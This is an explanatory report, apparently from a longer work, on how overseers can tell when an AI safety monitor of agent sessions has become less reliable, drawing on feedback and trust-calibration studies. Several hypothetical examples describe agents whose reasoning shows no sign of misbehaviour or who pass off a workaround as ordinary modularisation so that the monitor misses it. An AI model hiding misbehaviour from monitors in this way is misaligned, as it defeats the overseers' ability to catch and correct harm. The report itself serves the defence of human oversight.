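Auditors can save time by concentrating on sessions that scored just below the alert threshold. Suppose 30 of the 50 missed sessions are among the 500 that came closest to triggering an alert. Reading 100 of those at random would turn up six misses on average, while reading 100 from all the unflagged sessions would probably turn up one or none. But auditing only near the threshold would overlook bad sessions that the monitor scored as harmless, so some of the audit has to cover low scores too. To estimate the total number of misses, the auditor also has to account for the number of sessions in each score range.

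People may be willing to give up earnings for this kind of information if they know that things can change. In 2014 Navarro and Newell used an "observe or bet" task, in which people either watch an outcome without earning anything or bet on it without seeing the result. According to the summary in *Conference Papers*, a list from the University of New South Wales, people behaved as if change were more frequent than it was. Navarro and Newell argue that this is a reasonable mistake, because expecting too much change does little harm, while expecting too little can do a lot. Overseers whose managers judge them by how many alerts they close would have less reason to spend time on audits.

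### Agreement with one's own judgment

When people can't see outcomes, they often judge an aid by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, had 301 online workers predict whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. For each of 30 dates, workers made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer, but they never learned which predictions were correct.

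Most people felt sure about the first 20 dates, although most were wrong on six of them. Depending on the group, the model agreed with the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of these dates, but in every group it was right on 14 of the 20. On the last ten dates, which people found harder, every group saw the same predictions. Workers whose model had agreed with them more often were more willing to switch to its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

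Workers relied least on the model that agreed least with people, even though it could have corrected mistakes that people would never have caught themselves. It was right on all six dates where most people were confidently wrong, but wrong on six that most people got right, so it was no better overall.

Agreement is a good guide when the person is usually right and makes mistakes independently of the aid. If the person is right with probability *p* and the aid with probability *a*, then for two-choice questions:

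agreement = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)

If the aid's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, someone who is right 90% of the time will see their agreement with it fall from 82% to 58%, which they could notice fairly soon. For someone who is right 60% of the time, agreement falls only from 58% to 52%. Someone who is guessing will agree with the aid half the time, however accurate it is.

An overseer therefore has to be good at judging sessions to use agreement this way. They also have to judge each session before seeing the monitor's verdict, since someone who reads the summary first may agree only because it persuaded them.

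Agreement is also a poor guide when bad sessions are rare. In the running example, even an overseer who read every session and judged all of them correctly would agree with the monitor 97.9% of the time. If the monitor's hit rate fell to 50%, they would still agree 97.5% of the time. They would agree 99% of the time with a monitor that never flagged anything. Only agreement about the bad sessions would reveal the low hit rate, and an overseer who opens only alerts does not see the bad sessions the monitor missed.

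In Lu and Yin's second experiment, 466 people learned the model's overall accuracy, either 50% or 80%, after the first 20 dates. Their reliance then depended on that figure, and their earlier agreement with the model no longer had a clear effect. So overseers can use even one summary figure instead of agreement to decide how much to rely on a monitor, but the figure will mislead them if the monitor has changed since it was measured.

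A third experiment examined how sure people were of their own answers when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreeing with the model when they felt sure of their own answer made people rely on it less if they had mostly agreed with it on dates they felt sure about, but made no clear difference if they had mostly agreed on dates they felt unsure about. Lu and Yin warn that people who doubt their own expertise may not be alarmed enough when a model contradicts something they are sure of. This could easily apply to new overseers, or to overseers reviewing an agent's work in an unfamiliar field.

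### When two monitors agree

A second monitor can reveal the first one's misses without a large random audit, if the two make mistakes independently. Overseers investigate every alert from the second monitor and count how many of the confirmed bad sessions the first one also flagged. That share estimates the first monitor's hit rate. For example, if there are 100 bad sessions and the second monitor catches 90 of them, the first should have flagged about 81 of those 90 if its hit rate is still 90%, but only about 45 if its hit rate has fallen to 50%. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking some and seeing how many they catch again.

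The method fails if both monitors have the same fault. Suppose both read the agent's reasoning, and a new agent model leaves no sign of misbehaviour there in 44 of the 100 bad sessions. Each monitor still catches 90% of the other 56, or about 50. The first monitor flags about 45 of the 50 that the second catches, so its estimated hit rate is still 90%, although its true hit rate has fallen to 50%. Again, the overseers would see the same results if the number of bad sessions had fallen to 56.

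Agreement between monitors is more reassuring when they use different evidence. OpenAI's monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol when it read the chain of thought, but better when it saw only the actions. A second monitor that read only actions would therefore be less likely to share a fault caused by uninformative reasoning. Another AI model used to audit unflagged sessions might also miss what the monitor missed. Some human audits, or seeded test cases with known answers, would still be needed to check for shared faults.

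### Fluent explanations

People can also judge a signal by how convincing it sounds. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, some students saw only a one-line message stating the adviser's answer. Without feedback, the message wrongly changed between 16% and 19% of final answers, while a conversation wrongly changed between 38% and 48%.

But conversations gave people some useful evidence. On the first four questions, students without feedback accepted the adviser's answer in 81% of the disagreements where it was right and 48% of those where it was wrong. One-line messages were no more persuasive when they were right than when they were wrong. So an explanation can make a bad argument more appealing, but it can also expose one.

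People mainly recognized an AI adviser's bad arguments when they already felt sure of their own answer. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that the adviser's chance of persuading someone who was 90% confident was 17 percentage points higher when the adviser was right than when it was wrong. For someone who was 50% confident, the difference was only about one point. A fluent summary may therefore mislead overseers most when they know little about the task, which is also when they most want one.

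Tone may matter too, since advisers who began with flattery were more likely to persuade the person, even after accounting for how the person had opened the conversation. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. They also did not vary how confident the adviser sounded, so these experiments don't show whether a confident tone alone would make overseers trust a summary.

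### Outcomes that arrive late

Some misses are discovered later, for example when a customer finds that files are gone. An overseer can then learn about sessions that nobody audited, but by that time it may be hard to connect the harm to the monitor. Jones and colleagues note that real outcomes often have many causes, so people may not blame an adviser even when its advice was wrong.

Late discoveries can also make a monitor that has got worse look unchanged. Suppose 1,000 of a company's 100,000 monthly sessions are bad. A monitor with a 90% hit rate misses 100 of them. If a tenth of misses are eventually discovered, and half of those discoveries come within a month, overseers will know of five misses after a month and ten in the end.

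Now suppose the hit rate falls to 80%. The monitor misses 200 sessions, and ten of those surface within a month. An overseer who compares this month's ten with the ten that eventually surfaced from an earlier month will see no change, although the number of misses has doubled. For a fair comparison, the overseer has to count only the misses that surfaced within a month, which gives ten for this month and five for the earlier one.

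## Which kind of feedback teaches people what a signal is worth?

When verdicts are scarce or late, a colleague could work out how reliable a monitor is and give the overseer the figures, such as that 31% of last month's alerts were correct. This is validity feedback, which tells people how well each cue predicts the outcome and sometimes how heavily they have relied on that cue. Since the 1960s, psychologists have compared validity feedback with outcome feedback, which tells people how a particular case turned out, such as that yesterday's flagged session was harmless.

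### Verdicts or validities

In 1965 Newton had people predict school grades from four cues. He told five groups how closely their predictions matched the true grades overall. He also told some of these groups each cue's validity (how well it predicted the grades), how heavily they had weighted each cue, or both. According to Holzworth's summary, predictions became significantly more accurate in the three groups whose feedback included the validities.

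Todd and Hammond compared the two kinds of feedback directly in the same year, with the 72 students who estimated numbers from circles and pointers. One group saw the true number after each card, another compared how heavily it had relied on each cue with how well that cue predicted the true number, and a third did both. Students learned more from the comparison than from the true numbers, and adding the true numbers to the comparison did not help further.

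In a 1973 study, Hammond, Summers and Deane gave 30 students the outcome after every trial, information about the task, or both. The students did not need outcome feedback to improve, and it made their performance worse.

The probable reason is that outcomes are partly random, so someone who already has good weights but adjusts them after every surprise will keep moving away from them. Two experiments that Holzworth and Doherty ran with 58 students in 1976 fit this explanation. When people received outcomes on every trial, three kinds of extra feedback made no difference. When other groups received extra feedback without outcomes, their judgments became much more consistent and therefore more accurate.

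Knowing a monitor's precision could protect an overseer from the same mistake. At 31% precision, three alerts in a row will all be false about a third of the time.

Validity feedback can also draw on more evidence than any one person sees. If 20 overseers each find out whether two alerts a day were correct, they collect 200 verdicts in a five-day week, enough to estimate a precision of 31% with a standard error of about three percentage points. One overseer would need 100 working days to collect as many.

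None of these experiments changed the cues' validities partway through, so their results apply to shifts only by inference. The harm from outcome feedback is the finding least likely to carry over. When validities are fixed and people already know them, further outcomes can only distract. But after a shift, a run of surprising outcomes may be the first sign that the published figures are out of date, and an overseer who had learned to ignore outcomes would miss it.

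People can also learn from outcomes about cues that nobody has measured. In 1988 Klayman had 36 students learn to predict how a computer display would behave. Its behaviour depended on four to six cues, several of which he had not pointed out. The students discovered some of these from outcomes alone, and did better when they could design their own tests. An overseer who reads investigators' verdicts might notice that the bad sessions often involve renamed files, a pattern that would not appear in a report on the monitor's score and alerts.

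The two kinds of feedback may work best in sequence. In a small 1974 experiment, Steinmann found that people who had compared the weights they gave to cues with the cues' validities later made better use of outcome feedback.

### Which part of the feedback does the work?

Validity feedback often comes with other information. In 1989 Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor reviewed the research and divided this combined feedback into three parts. The examples here apply each part to an overseer's work.

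| Part of the feedback | What it describes | Example for an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Task information | How the cues relate to the outcome | "Of the alerts scored 9 or 10, 60% were correct." |
| Cognitive information | How the person uses the cues | "You treated 90% of the alerts scored 9 or 10 as serious." |
| Functional validity information | How the person's judgments relate to the outcome | "Your verdicts matched the investigators' 85% of the time." |

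The review concluded that the package as a whole improves judgment and that task information is the part that influences performance. Balzer and three other colleagues tested this in 1992 by having 133 students predict how many games baseball teams would win. The students returned a week later, received some combination of the three parts or no feedback, and predicted again. Those whose feedback included task information did significantly better than those who received none. Nystedt and Magnusson found much the same in 1973 with 12 students who judged other students' achievement from test results. Knowing how valid each test was helped the students substantially, but learning about their own judgments added nothing.

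This is convenient for an organisation because task information describes the monitor, so a security team could publish one set of figures for everyone without modelling each overseer's habits. Cognitive information may still help a manager who wants to know whether people have acted on the figures.

Some of the more realistic evidence comes from medical training. In 1986 Wigton, Patil and Hoellerich had medical students learn to diagnose urinary tract infections from simulated cases. Students who were shown the weight they gave each symptom beside the correct weight became more accurate than students told only whether each diagnosis was right. In the group's 1984 report, students told only the outcomes partly corrected their weights for the most important symptoms but hardly changed the rest. Overseers told only whether they were right might likewise learn how much weight to give a severity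 score but not a minor warning sign.

Feedback on validities has not worked best in every medical experiment. Tape, Kripal and Wigton (1992) had 60 medical students learn to predict the risk of death from heart disease from five risk factors. Students who saw the correct probability after each case improved markedly, while those who compared the weights they gave the factors with the correct weights did no better than students without feedback. The researchers suggest that seeing the correct weights helps more when the relations between cues and outcome are complex and people do not know how to combine the cues.

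Unlike ordinary outcomes, the probabilities in that experiment don't depend on luck. A student who is told that a patient had a 20% risk of dying learns the risk itself, but one who is told only that the patient survived can't tell whether the risk was low or the patient was lucky. Nobody can give an overseer the true probability that a session is bad, but past cases provide an estimate. In 1986 Sniezek and Reeves gave 64 students the average past outcome for the cue value in front of them, and the students' predictions became much more accurate. An overseer given the same help would see, beside a score of 8, that 20 of the last 50 sessions with that score were bad.

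A single past case works less well than summary statistics. In Sniezek's 1988 follow-up study of 84 students, averages and ranges made predictions more consistent and accurate, though students still made too little use of them. One randomly chosen past case improved how students weighted the cues but made their predictions less consistent and less accurate.

General warnings seem to do even less. In several experiments in the 1970s, Brehmer and colleagues told people that a task was uncertain and explained how to handle the uncertainty, but found no benefit. In one experiment, students who learned how much error to expect from the best possible strategy did worse than those who did not. If these findings carry over to AI monitoring, a notice that "the monitor can make mistakes" will teach overseers very little about how often it does.

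### Why validities help less with yes-or-no judgments

In most of the experiments where validity feedback helped, people estimated a number. Overseers often have to make yes-or-no judgments, and the best-known large experiment on that kind of judgment found no benefit. In *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* (Castellan, 1972), 972 students predicted on each of 300 trials whether a left or a right arrow would appear. The cues were a figure's shape (square or triangle) and the direction of the bars that formed it. Everyone saw the correct arrow after each prediction.

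Most groups also saw a five-second message every 10 or 20 trials. It showed the cues' validities, the student's own cue weights, both, or the student's percentage of correct predictions. The figures covered the last 10 or 20 trials, all trials so far, or both, shown separately. In task A, one cue was useless and the other had a validity of .64. In task B, the validities were .36 and .60.

The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in the last 100 trials. Students who saw no messages scored 73.6% in task A and 71.1% in task B.

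| Message | A: recent trials | A: all trials | A: both periods | B: recent trials | B: all trials | B: both periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue validities | 75.1 | 73.4 | 74.7 | 69.5 | 67.4 | 70.1 |
| Own cue weights | 75.6 | 73.1 | 72.8 | 70.3 | 69.9 | 71.0 |
| Validities and own weights | 71.3 | 70.4 | 75.0 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 69.6 |
| Percentage correct | 71.3 | 75.1 | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.8 | 72.2 |

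Castellan found no systematic difference in accuracy between the four kinds of message. A closer analysis of which arrow students chose for each figure suggested that those who saw weights or validities did slightly worse than those who saw only outcomes, mainly early in the experiment. Students had room to improve, since a student who always followed the better cue would have been right about 82% of the time in task A and 80% in task B.

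In task B, the best strategy was to follow the stronger cue every time, even when the weaker one disagreed. Messages giving the validities as .36 and .60 may have encouraged students to use both cues, giving the weaker one less weight, as a person should when estimating a number. When the cues conflicted in the first 100 trials, students without messages followed the stronger one about 61% of the time, compared with about 55% for those who saw validities based on all trials. In task A, where the message showed that one cue was worthless, students who saw recent validities learned faster at first. Castellan concluded that such reminders help when a cue is irrelevant, but that outcomes are enough when every cue is useful.

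The messages also didn't show whether a square pointed to the left arrow or the right one, which students needed to know. Each cue had only a weight from 0 to 1. *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* (2009) reports three experiments on this problem. Extra feedback helped with yes-or-no cues if it let people work out which way each cue pointed. People then seem to have added up the evidence from the cues, even though the task did not follow a simple additive rule.

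An experiment on ageing gives some further support. In 1997, Chasseigne, Mullet and Stewart told people how each cue was related to the outcome, including one cue whose high values predicted low outcomes. This improved performance among people aged 20 to 30 and 65 to 75, but not among those aged 76 to 90.

An alert is obviously a bad sign, but other signals are harder to interpret. Suppose a monitor reports whether an agent discussed its permissions before acting. An overseer who learns that this signal has a validity of .4 still won't know whether it is a good or a bad sign. A sentence such as "12 of 100 sessions with this sign were bad, compared with 2 of 100 without it" gives both the direction and the strength. The form of feedback matters for numerical judgments too. Castellan recounts that Hammond found in 1971 that a graph or a description in words helped people learn a curved relation,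 but a correlation did not.

A low severity score is less reliable when the monitor could not read the agent's reasoning, so the figures for scores would have to be reported separately for sessions where it could read the reasoning and sessions where it could not.

### How far back should the figures go?

After a shift in a monitor's reliability, the period that validity feedback covers can matter more than anything else about the feedback. Suppose a monitor's precision has been 0.8 for 200 checked alerts and then falls to 0.3. After 20 more checked alerts, the average over all 220 is still (160 + 6)/220, or about 0.75. The average over the last 20 has an expected value of 0.3, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/20), or about 0.10.

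| Checked alerts since the fall | Expected average, all alerts | Expected average, last 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The long average would take 800 alerts after the fall to reach 0.4, or 400 working days at two checked alerts a day. An overseer who received this average every week would be getting a correctly calculated figure that no longer described the monitor.

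Castellan points out that a statistic based on the last *m* trials is about √(*n*/*m*) times as variable as one based on all *n*, so a window of 10 makes it 3.2 times as variable at trial 100 and 4.5 times at trial 200. This added noise may be why feedback on recent trials tended to hinder people when it had any effect. But the validities in that experiment never changed, so a short window could only add noise, and the results don't show whether it helps after a shift.

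Despite the noise, a block of 20 alerts is usually enough to detect a large fall in precision. If precision is still 0.8, 11 or fewer of the 20 alerts will be correct only about 1% of the time. If precision has fallen to 0.3, this will happen more than 99% of the time. A team could therefore investigate whenever 11 or fewer are correct and seldom be wrong. But this rule would detect a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 only 11% of the time. Detecting that smaller fall needs a longer window, which would be slower to show a collapse.

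Showing both averages would avoid having to choose between them. In Castellan's experiment, people who saw figures for both periods, or no figures at all, made more correct predictions than those who saw only one. Of the 13 groups, the students who saw their percentage correct for both periods scored highest in the last 100 trials of each task. Luck probably contributed to the top score among so many groups, and nobody in the experiment had a change to detect. The better argument for showing both averages is that a recent figure far below the longer-term one is evidence of a shift.

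A team that knows when a developer updated the monitor can give better feedback by counting only the sessions the new version checked. That count will be small at first, so the feedback should include it. For example, "three of 10 alerts correct since Tuesday's update" is much more informative to an overseer than "30%".

### Feedback while reliability is changing

Few experiments have tested feedback when a cue's validity changes. Dudycha, Dumoff and Dudycha studied a rise or fall in validity and also varied how much information students had about the change. According to Holzworth's summary, the amount of information had no systematic effect. This suggests that people may not use what they learn about a change, although one experiment with a single cue can't establish that.

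*The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) examines how performance feedback influences people's trust in automation whose reliability changes, and their confidence in themselves. Self-confidence matters because people decide whether to rely on an aid partly by comparing it with themselves. The chess players whose AI adviser got worse learned only whether their final move was good, and their confidence in their own play fell.

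Feedback that separates the monitor's record from the overseer's could prevent this confusion. Suppose an overseer closes 20 sessions after reading reassuring summaries, and eight turn out to be bad. An overseer told only that they were right 60% of the time may doubt their own judgment. Learning that the summaries left out the harmful action in seven of the eight bad sessions would give them reason to doubt the monitor instead.

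It is not obvious which of these records would help more if an organisation could provide only one. *Feedback on system or operator performance* (Sarter and Lu, 2019) compared them in an experiment with two groups of ten people, to see which was more useful for noticing changes in reliability and using automation appropriately. In principle, feedback on the monitor should be more useful after an update, because only the monitor has changed. Feedback on the overseer should matter more for new staff, who may not know how well they judge sessions without the monitor.

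In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025), making an automated adviser more transparent helped people use its advice more accurately and decide faster. Feedback meant to calibrate their trust did not improve how accurately they used the advice or add to the benefits of transparency. This is compatible with the older finding that people gain most from information about the task, though transparency and cue validities are different kinds of information.

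A related approach applies the lens model to the aid itself. *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance* examines whether information about the aid helps people work with decision aids of varying quality and trust them appropriately. *Trust, automation, and feedback* argues that, before making their own judgments, people can use a description of how an aid makes its judgments and how well it performs. An overseer might learn, for example, that a monitor weighs deleted files heavily and outgoing network traffic very little. This would help them predict where the monitor will fail on new kinds of work before any verdicts have come in.

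### When the verdicts are wrong

Validity figures depend on reviewers' verdicts, which are sometimes wrong. In 1973 Connolly and Miklausich gave people feedback with three levels of error in two judgment tasks. More error led to worse performance, mainly by making people less consistent. They also found some evidence that learning from more accurate feedback was more stable.

*Adaptive behaviour and feedback processing integrate experience and instruction in reinforcement learning* (Schiffer, Siletti and colleagues, 2017) tested how people learn when feedback is unreliable and the rule can change suddenly. In one experiment, the researchers analysed data from 15 people who learned which of two keys went with each of two pictures. In three-quarters of the blocks, the rule reversed once without notice. After each response, a smiling or sad face showed whether it was correct, but the face was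 accurate 87.5%, 75% or 62.5% of the time.

After a reversal, people chose correctly 85% of the time with the most reliable feedback and 58% of the time with the least reliable. On average, they took 3.6 trials to first apply the new rule twice in a row with the most reliable feedback, and 6.7 with the least.

The researchers also tested whether beliefs about feedback matter by describing some blocks with 75% reliability as reliable and others as unreliable. People took 4.9 trials to settle on the new rule when they believed the feedback was reliable and 6.1 when they did not, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Before any reversal, they were more likely to switch rules after a surprising sad face if they thought the feedback was reliable (16% compared with 12%). So overseers may be slower to act on good evidence if their organisation exaggerates its reviewers' mistakes,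 and may overreact if it hides those mistakes.

Mislabelling makes a shift look smaller than it is. If reviewers label a proportion *r* of alerts correctly, whatever the truth, and the true precision is *p*, the apparent precision is:

apparent precision = *rp* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)

The table applies this to a fall in precision from 0.8 to 0.3, using the reliability levels from Schiffer and colleagues' experiment. The last column is for an overseer who starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the fall has happened, as in the earlier calculation, and who also knows the reviewers' error rate.

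| Reviewers' accuracy | Apparent precision before | Apparent precision after | Checked alerts needed to reach even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 8 |
| 87.5% | 0.73 | 0.35 | 15 |
| 75% | 0.65 | 0.40 | 36 |
| 62.5% | 0.58 | 0.45 | 146 |

If reviewers are right three-quarters of the time, a drop in the signal's reliability looks half as large as it is, and an overseer needs more than four times as many verdicts to detect it. A team might therefore learn about a change sooner by checking fewer alerts more carefully.

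Errors make estimates of what the monitor misses even less accurate. In the running example, ten of the 9,712 unflagged sessions are bad. Reviewers who read all of them and wrongly judged 1% of the harmless ones to be bad would report about 97 misses that never happened.

Some investigations also end without a clear answer. In a 1973 study by Bonaiuto, people appeared to change their minds less after ambiguous outcomes than after exact ones. Overseers who receive many verdicts of "possibly harmful" may therefore keep their old opinion of a monitor that has become worse.

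Reviewers' mistakes are particularly misleading when the monitor causes them. In the study of Microsoft's browser agent, people accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers after reading an account of the agent's work. Suppose reviewers who read a monitor's explanation accept its false alerts at the same rate, about 46%, and always recognise its correct ones. A fall in precision from 0.8 to 0.3 would then look to them like a fall from 0.89 to 0.62, and they would still think most of the monitor's alerts were correct.

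An organisation can estimate how often reviewers make ordinary errors by having two people review some of the same sessions. Two reviewers who make mistakes independently will agree on 82% of yes-or-no verdicts if each is right 90% of the time, and on about 63% if each is right 75% of the time. Neither reviewer should see the monitor's explanation first, or both may make the same mistake.

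## Can displays, notices and test cases show overseers that a signal has changed?

Overseers can detect a change in a monitor from verdicts on past sessions only after enough verdicts have accumulated. They could learn about some changes sooner, because a developer who updates a monitor knows the date of the update and can announce it. Other changes, such as a slow drift in the tasks people give their agents, happen on no particular date and may go unnoticed.

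### Announcing a change

Even a notice without details can save a lot of time. In the earlier example, an overseer who started with odds of 1 to 99 that a monitor's precision had dropped from 0.8 to 0.3 needed about eight checked alerts to reach even odds. Suppose one update in five causes such a drop. An overseer who hears about an update can then start from odds of 1 to 4 and needs only two or three checked alerts. For a drop from 0.8 to 0.7, the notice reduces the number of checked alerts needed from about 160 to about 50, or from sixteen weeks to five at two alerts a day. The overseer also knows which verdicts concern the new version.

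People may gain less than this in practice. *Categorical Change* (Wismer, 2018) tested warnings in four experiments. People sorted images into two categories across 400 trials, with feedback on their answers. After trial 150, something about the task changed, either at once or gradually over the next 100 trials. Some groups were warned what would change, but not in which direction or by how much.

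| What changed | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|
| How common each category was (from equal to 3:1) | Slightly higher accuracy afterwards (69%, compared with 66%) |
| Points for each correct answer (from 100 and 100 to 150 and 50) | Some benefit on a few measures, but people hardly adapted at all |
| The range of images, with the same easily stated rule | Smaller gains at first, but no difference by the end |
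| The range of images, with the same rule, which was hard to put into words | Higher accuracy afterwards |

The first experiment is the closest to a change in the base rate of bad sessions. Its 145 participants diagnosed imaginary patients from the height of a bar. One group faced no change, but for the others, disease A became three times as common as disease B. The warning read "One category is now more frequent than the other", so people had to work out which one. After the change, they should have answered "B" only when the bar was at least three times as likely to come from a patient with B as from one with A. By the end, people who had faced a sudden change were using a threshold of about two times, whether or not they had been warned.

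Wismer concludes that warnings did not help people adapt to the new base rate, perhaps because people learn base rates without deliberate thought. The difference in accuracy suggests a small benefit, but it was one of many comparisons and could be due to chance.

Warnings can also do harm when nothing needs relearning. In the third experiment the old rule still worked, and Wismer suggests that people who expected a change may have altered their strategy unnecessarily. Overseers who receive a notice about every minor update might likewise abandon good habits, or stop reading the notices. A notice that gives the direction and size of the change should avoid much of this, though Wismer did not test one.

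An update that makes a monitor more accurate can also cause trouble. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, found that such an update can make a person and an AI less accurate as a team. People learn where an AI tends to fail and check its work there, so what they have learned misleads them if an update moves the failures elsewhere.

Suppose an overseer knows that a monitor is good at spotting harmful file deletions but poor at spotting harmful network traffic, so they read every unflagged session that involves network traffic and recognise all the harmful ones. The table shows what happens if they keep doing this after an update.

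| | Old monitor | New monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Flags among 50 bad deletion sessions | 48 | 42 |
| Flags among 50 bad network sessions | 25 | 42 |
| Bad sessions the monitor catches in total | 73 | 84 |
| Bad sessions the monitor and overseer catch together | 98 | 92 |

The new monitor catches 11 more bad sessions, but the number that escape both monitor and overseer rises from two to eight.

Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if it fits what users have already learned. They found that standard machine-learning methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks, and they proposed a training method that penalises new errors. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* reports that developers can gain some compatibility without a significant loss of accuracy. It recommends that, when compatibility would reduce accuracy too much, developers explain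 to users how the model has changed.

An explanation of an update is most useful when it covers the new errors. When Apollo Research tested Anthropic's updated classifier on unseen attacks, the classifier missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Users would learn more from a list of those attacks than from the fall in the overall miss rate, because they could see which of their old assumptions no longer hold.

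*What Lies Beneath?* (2023) examines whether people can detect an unannounced change of model. It cites Reddit discussions about GitHub Copilot's code suggestions, and a backlash against updates to the chatbot Replika, as signs that they may be able to. But those users saw everything the model produced, while an overseer does not see what a monitor has missed.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises two other findings. Zhang and colleagues found that users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. Pareek and colleagues found that just telling people a model had been updated could help repair their trust after failures. Such a notice is useful if the update fixed the problem, but otherwise it could restore trust in a monitor that is still unreliable.

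### Displays that change with the signal

A display can also show a program's confidence in the current case. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested this with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the network's overall reliability, while the others also saw continual updates on its confidence.

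Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This is some of the best evidence for a live display, because the participants were experts and the experiment measured how safely they flew, not only how they rated their trust. But the experiment compared one kind of information with another during a short series of flights, and did not test whether pilots would notice a lasting fall in the aid's reliability.

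A monitor's reported confidence can reveal a problem only if the monitor's input contains some sign of it. If an agent's reasoning is missing from a session, a well-designed monitor can report low confidence. But if a new agent describes a workaround as ordinary modularisation, the monitor may miss the problem and still report high confidence. Displaying what information the monitor had, such as "reasoning available for 20% of this session", would at least reveal missing reasoning without relying on the monitor's reported confidence.

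More information about the advice itself also helped in *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, in which people managed missions for uncrewed vehicles by agreeing or disagreeing with automated advice. A more transparent display improved participants' accuracy and speed, reduced their workload and increased their trust.

The feedback meant to calibrate trust did not improve accuracy, perhaps because it gave people no new evidence about the advice. When a person's trust seemed inappropriate, a message told them to take their time and check the display carefully. The result is therefore stronger evidence against general reminders than against showing people how often a monitor is right.

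Showing uncertainty can affect people's opinion of a tool in one way and how long they keep using it in another. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 gig drivers a tool that estimated their earnings and recommended when to work. Thirty-three of them used it for the full seven days. The drivers saw one of four displays: average weekly earnings, average daily earnings, a range from pessimistic to optimistic, or the same range with more cautious wording. All four included hourly estimates.

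Before drivers used the tool, their trust in it on a five-point scale was 4.2 among those who saw the plain range, 3.4 among those who saw the cautiously worded range, and 3.3 among those who saw only a weekly average. Yet drivers who saw daily averages or the cautiously worded range were about 27 percentage points more likely than the weekly-average group to keep relying on the tool from one day to the next. Chen and colleagues suggest that these two displays gave drivers more realistic expectations.

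This explanation is plausible but uncertain. Each group had only about 13 drivers, and the researchers counted anyone who didn't complete the next day's survey as relying less. The tool used the same historical data throughout, so the study doesn't show whether a range helps people notice a change.

Ranges would be useful after an update, when few alerts have been checked. If three of the first ten checked alerts are correct, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 60%. An overseer who sees this range can tell that 30% is only a rough estimate and that the old precision of 80% almost certainly no longer holds. But people may give more weight to one end of a range. Three of the four interviewed drivers who had seen ranges said they focused to some extent on the optimistic figure.

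### Interfaces that respond to trust

The same display may not suit an overseer who trusts a monitor too much and one who trusts it too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested interfaces that changed with the user's trust. Members of the public each answered 30 science questions, and doctors each diagnosed 30 patients. For each problem, they answered alone, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer and learned the correct one. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

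Without any adjustment, people's mistakes were closely related to their trust in the AI. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% at other times.

The adjusted interface gave an explanation supporting the AI's answer when trust was 4 or lower, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was 9 or 10. The table shows the results for science questions on which people initially disagreed with advice from Llama 3.1, a language model. Each condition had 30 people.

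| | Same display throughout | Display adjusted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice that people with low trust rejected | 65% | 44% |
| Wrong advice that people with high trust accepted | 56% | 42% |
| Correct final answers when trust was low or high | 58% | 68% |

In experiments with a simulated AI, explanations worked less well when everyone saw them all the time. Showing supporting explanations on every problem even lowered the doctors' accuracy. This may be because people read an explanation more carefully when it appears only occasionally.

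A ten-second pause before the final answer also reduced errors when trust was high. The message in the vehicle experiment, which only advised people to take their time, had no such effect. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but forcing people to wait may work better than asking them to be careful. Showing the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds did not help people with low trust. The message was also untrue, because the AI was doing no extra work, and overseers who discovered this would have good reason to distrust the display.

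These interfaces respond to the person's trust, not to the signal's reliability. They are therefore most useful when trust lags behind a change, such as when a monitor has become worse and an overseer who still trusts it needs reasons for doubt. But if the overseer has correctly lost trust, the interface would start giving reasons to trust the failing monitor. The AI's reliability did not change partway through these experiments, so they do not show how often this would happen.

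An organisation would also have to know how much its overseers trust the monitor. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from how the interactions had gone, but the best of their five methods correlated only .51 with people's own trust ratings. Okamura and Yamada, in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, propose detecting poorly calibrated trust from a person's behaviour. For example, an interface could prompt an overseer who opens only one alert in twenty when a third of them are correct. But the organisation would need current figures on the monitor's accuracy to know this, and those are hardest to get just after a change.

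### Seeded test cases

An organisation can get some of those figures without waiting for real misbehaviour by planting cases whose answers it already knows. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener then learns that it was a test if they raised the alarm, or that they missed something if they let the bag through.

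The tests let an airport measure how often its screeners detect a threat. Real weapons are far too rare to provide such a figure.

It is harder to establish whether the tests make screeners better at finding real weapons, because nobody knows how many get through. The most relevant evidence comes from a 2007 laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues. Brief periods of practice, in which targets were common and people received full feedback, helped them keep finding targets when these became rare and feedback stopped. Practice made people more willing to report a target but no better at telling targets from harmless objects, so they would also raise more false alarms. An overseer searching for a serious incident may find those extra false alarms acceptable.

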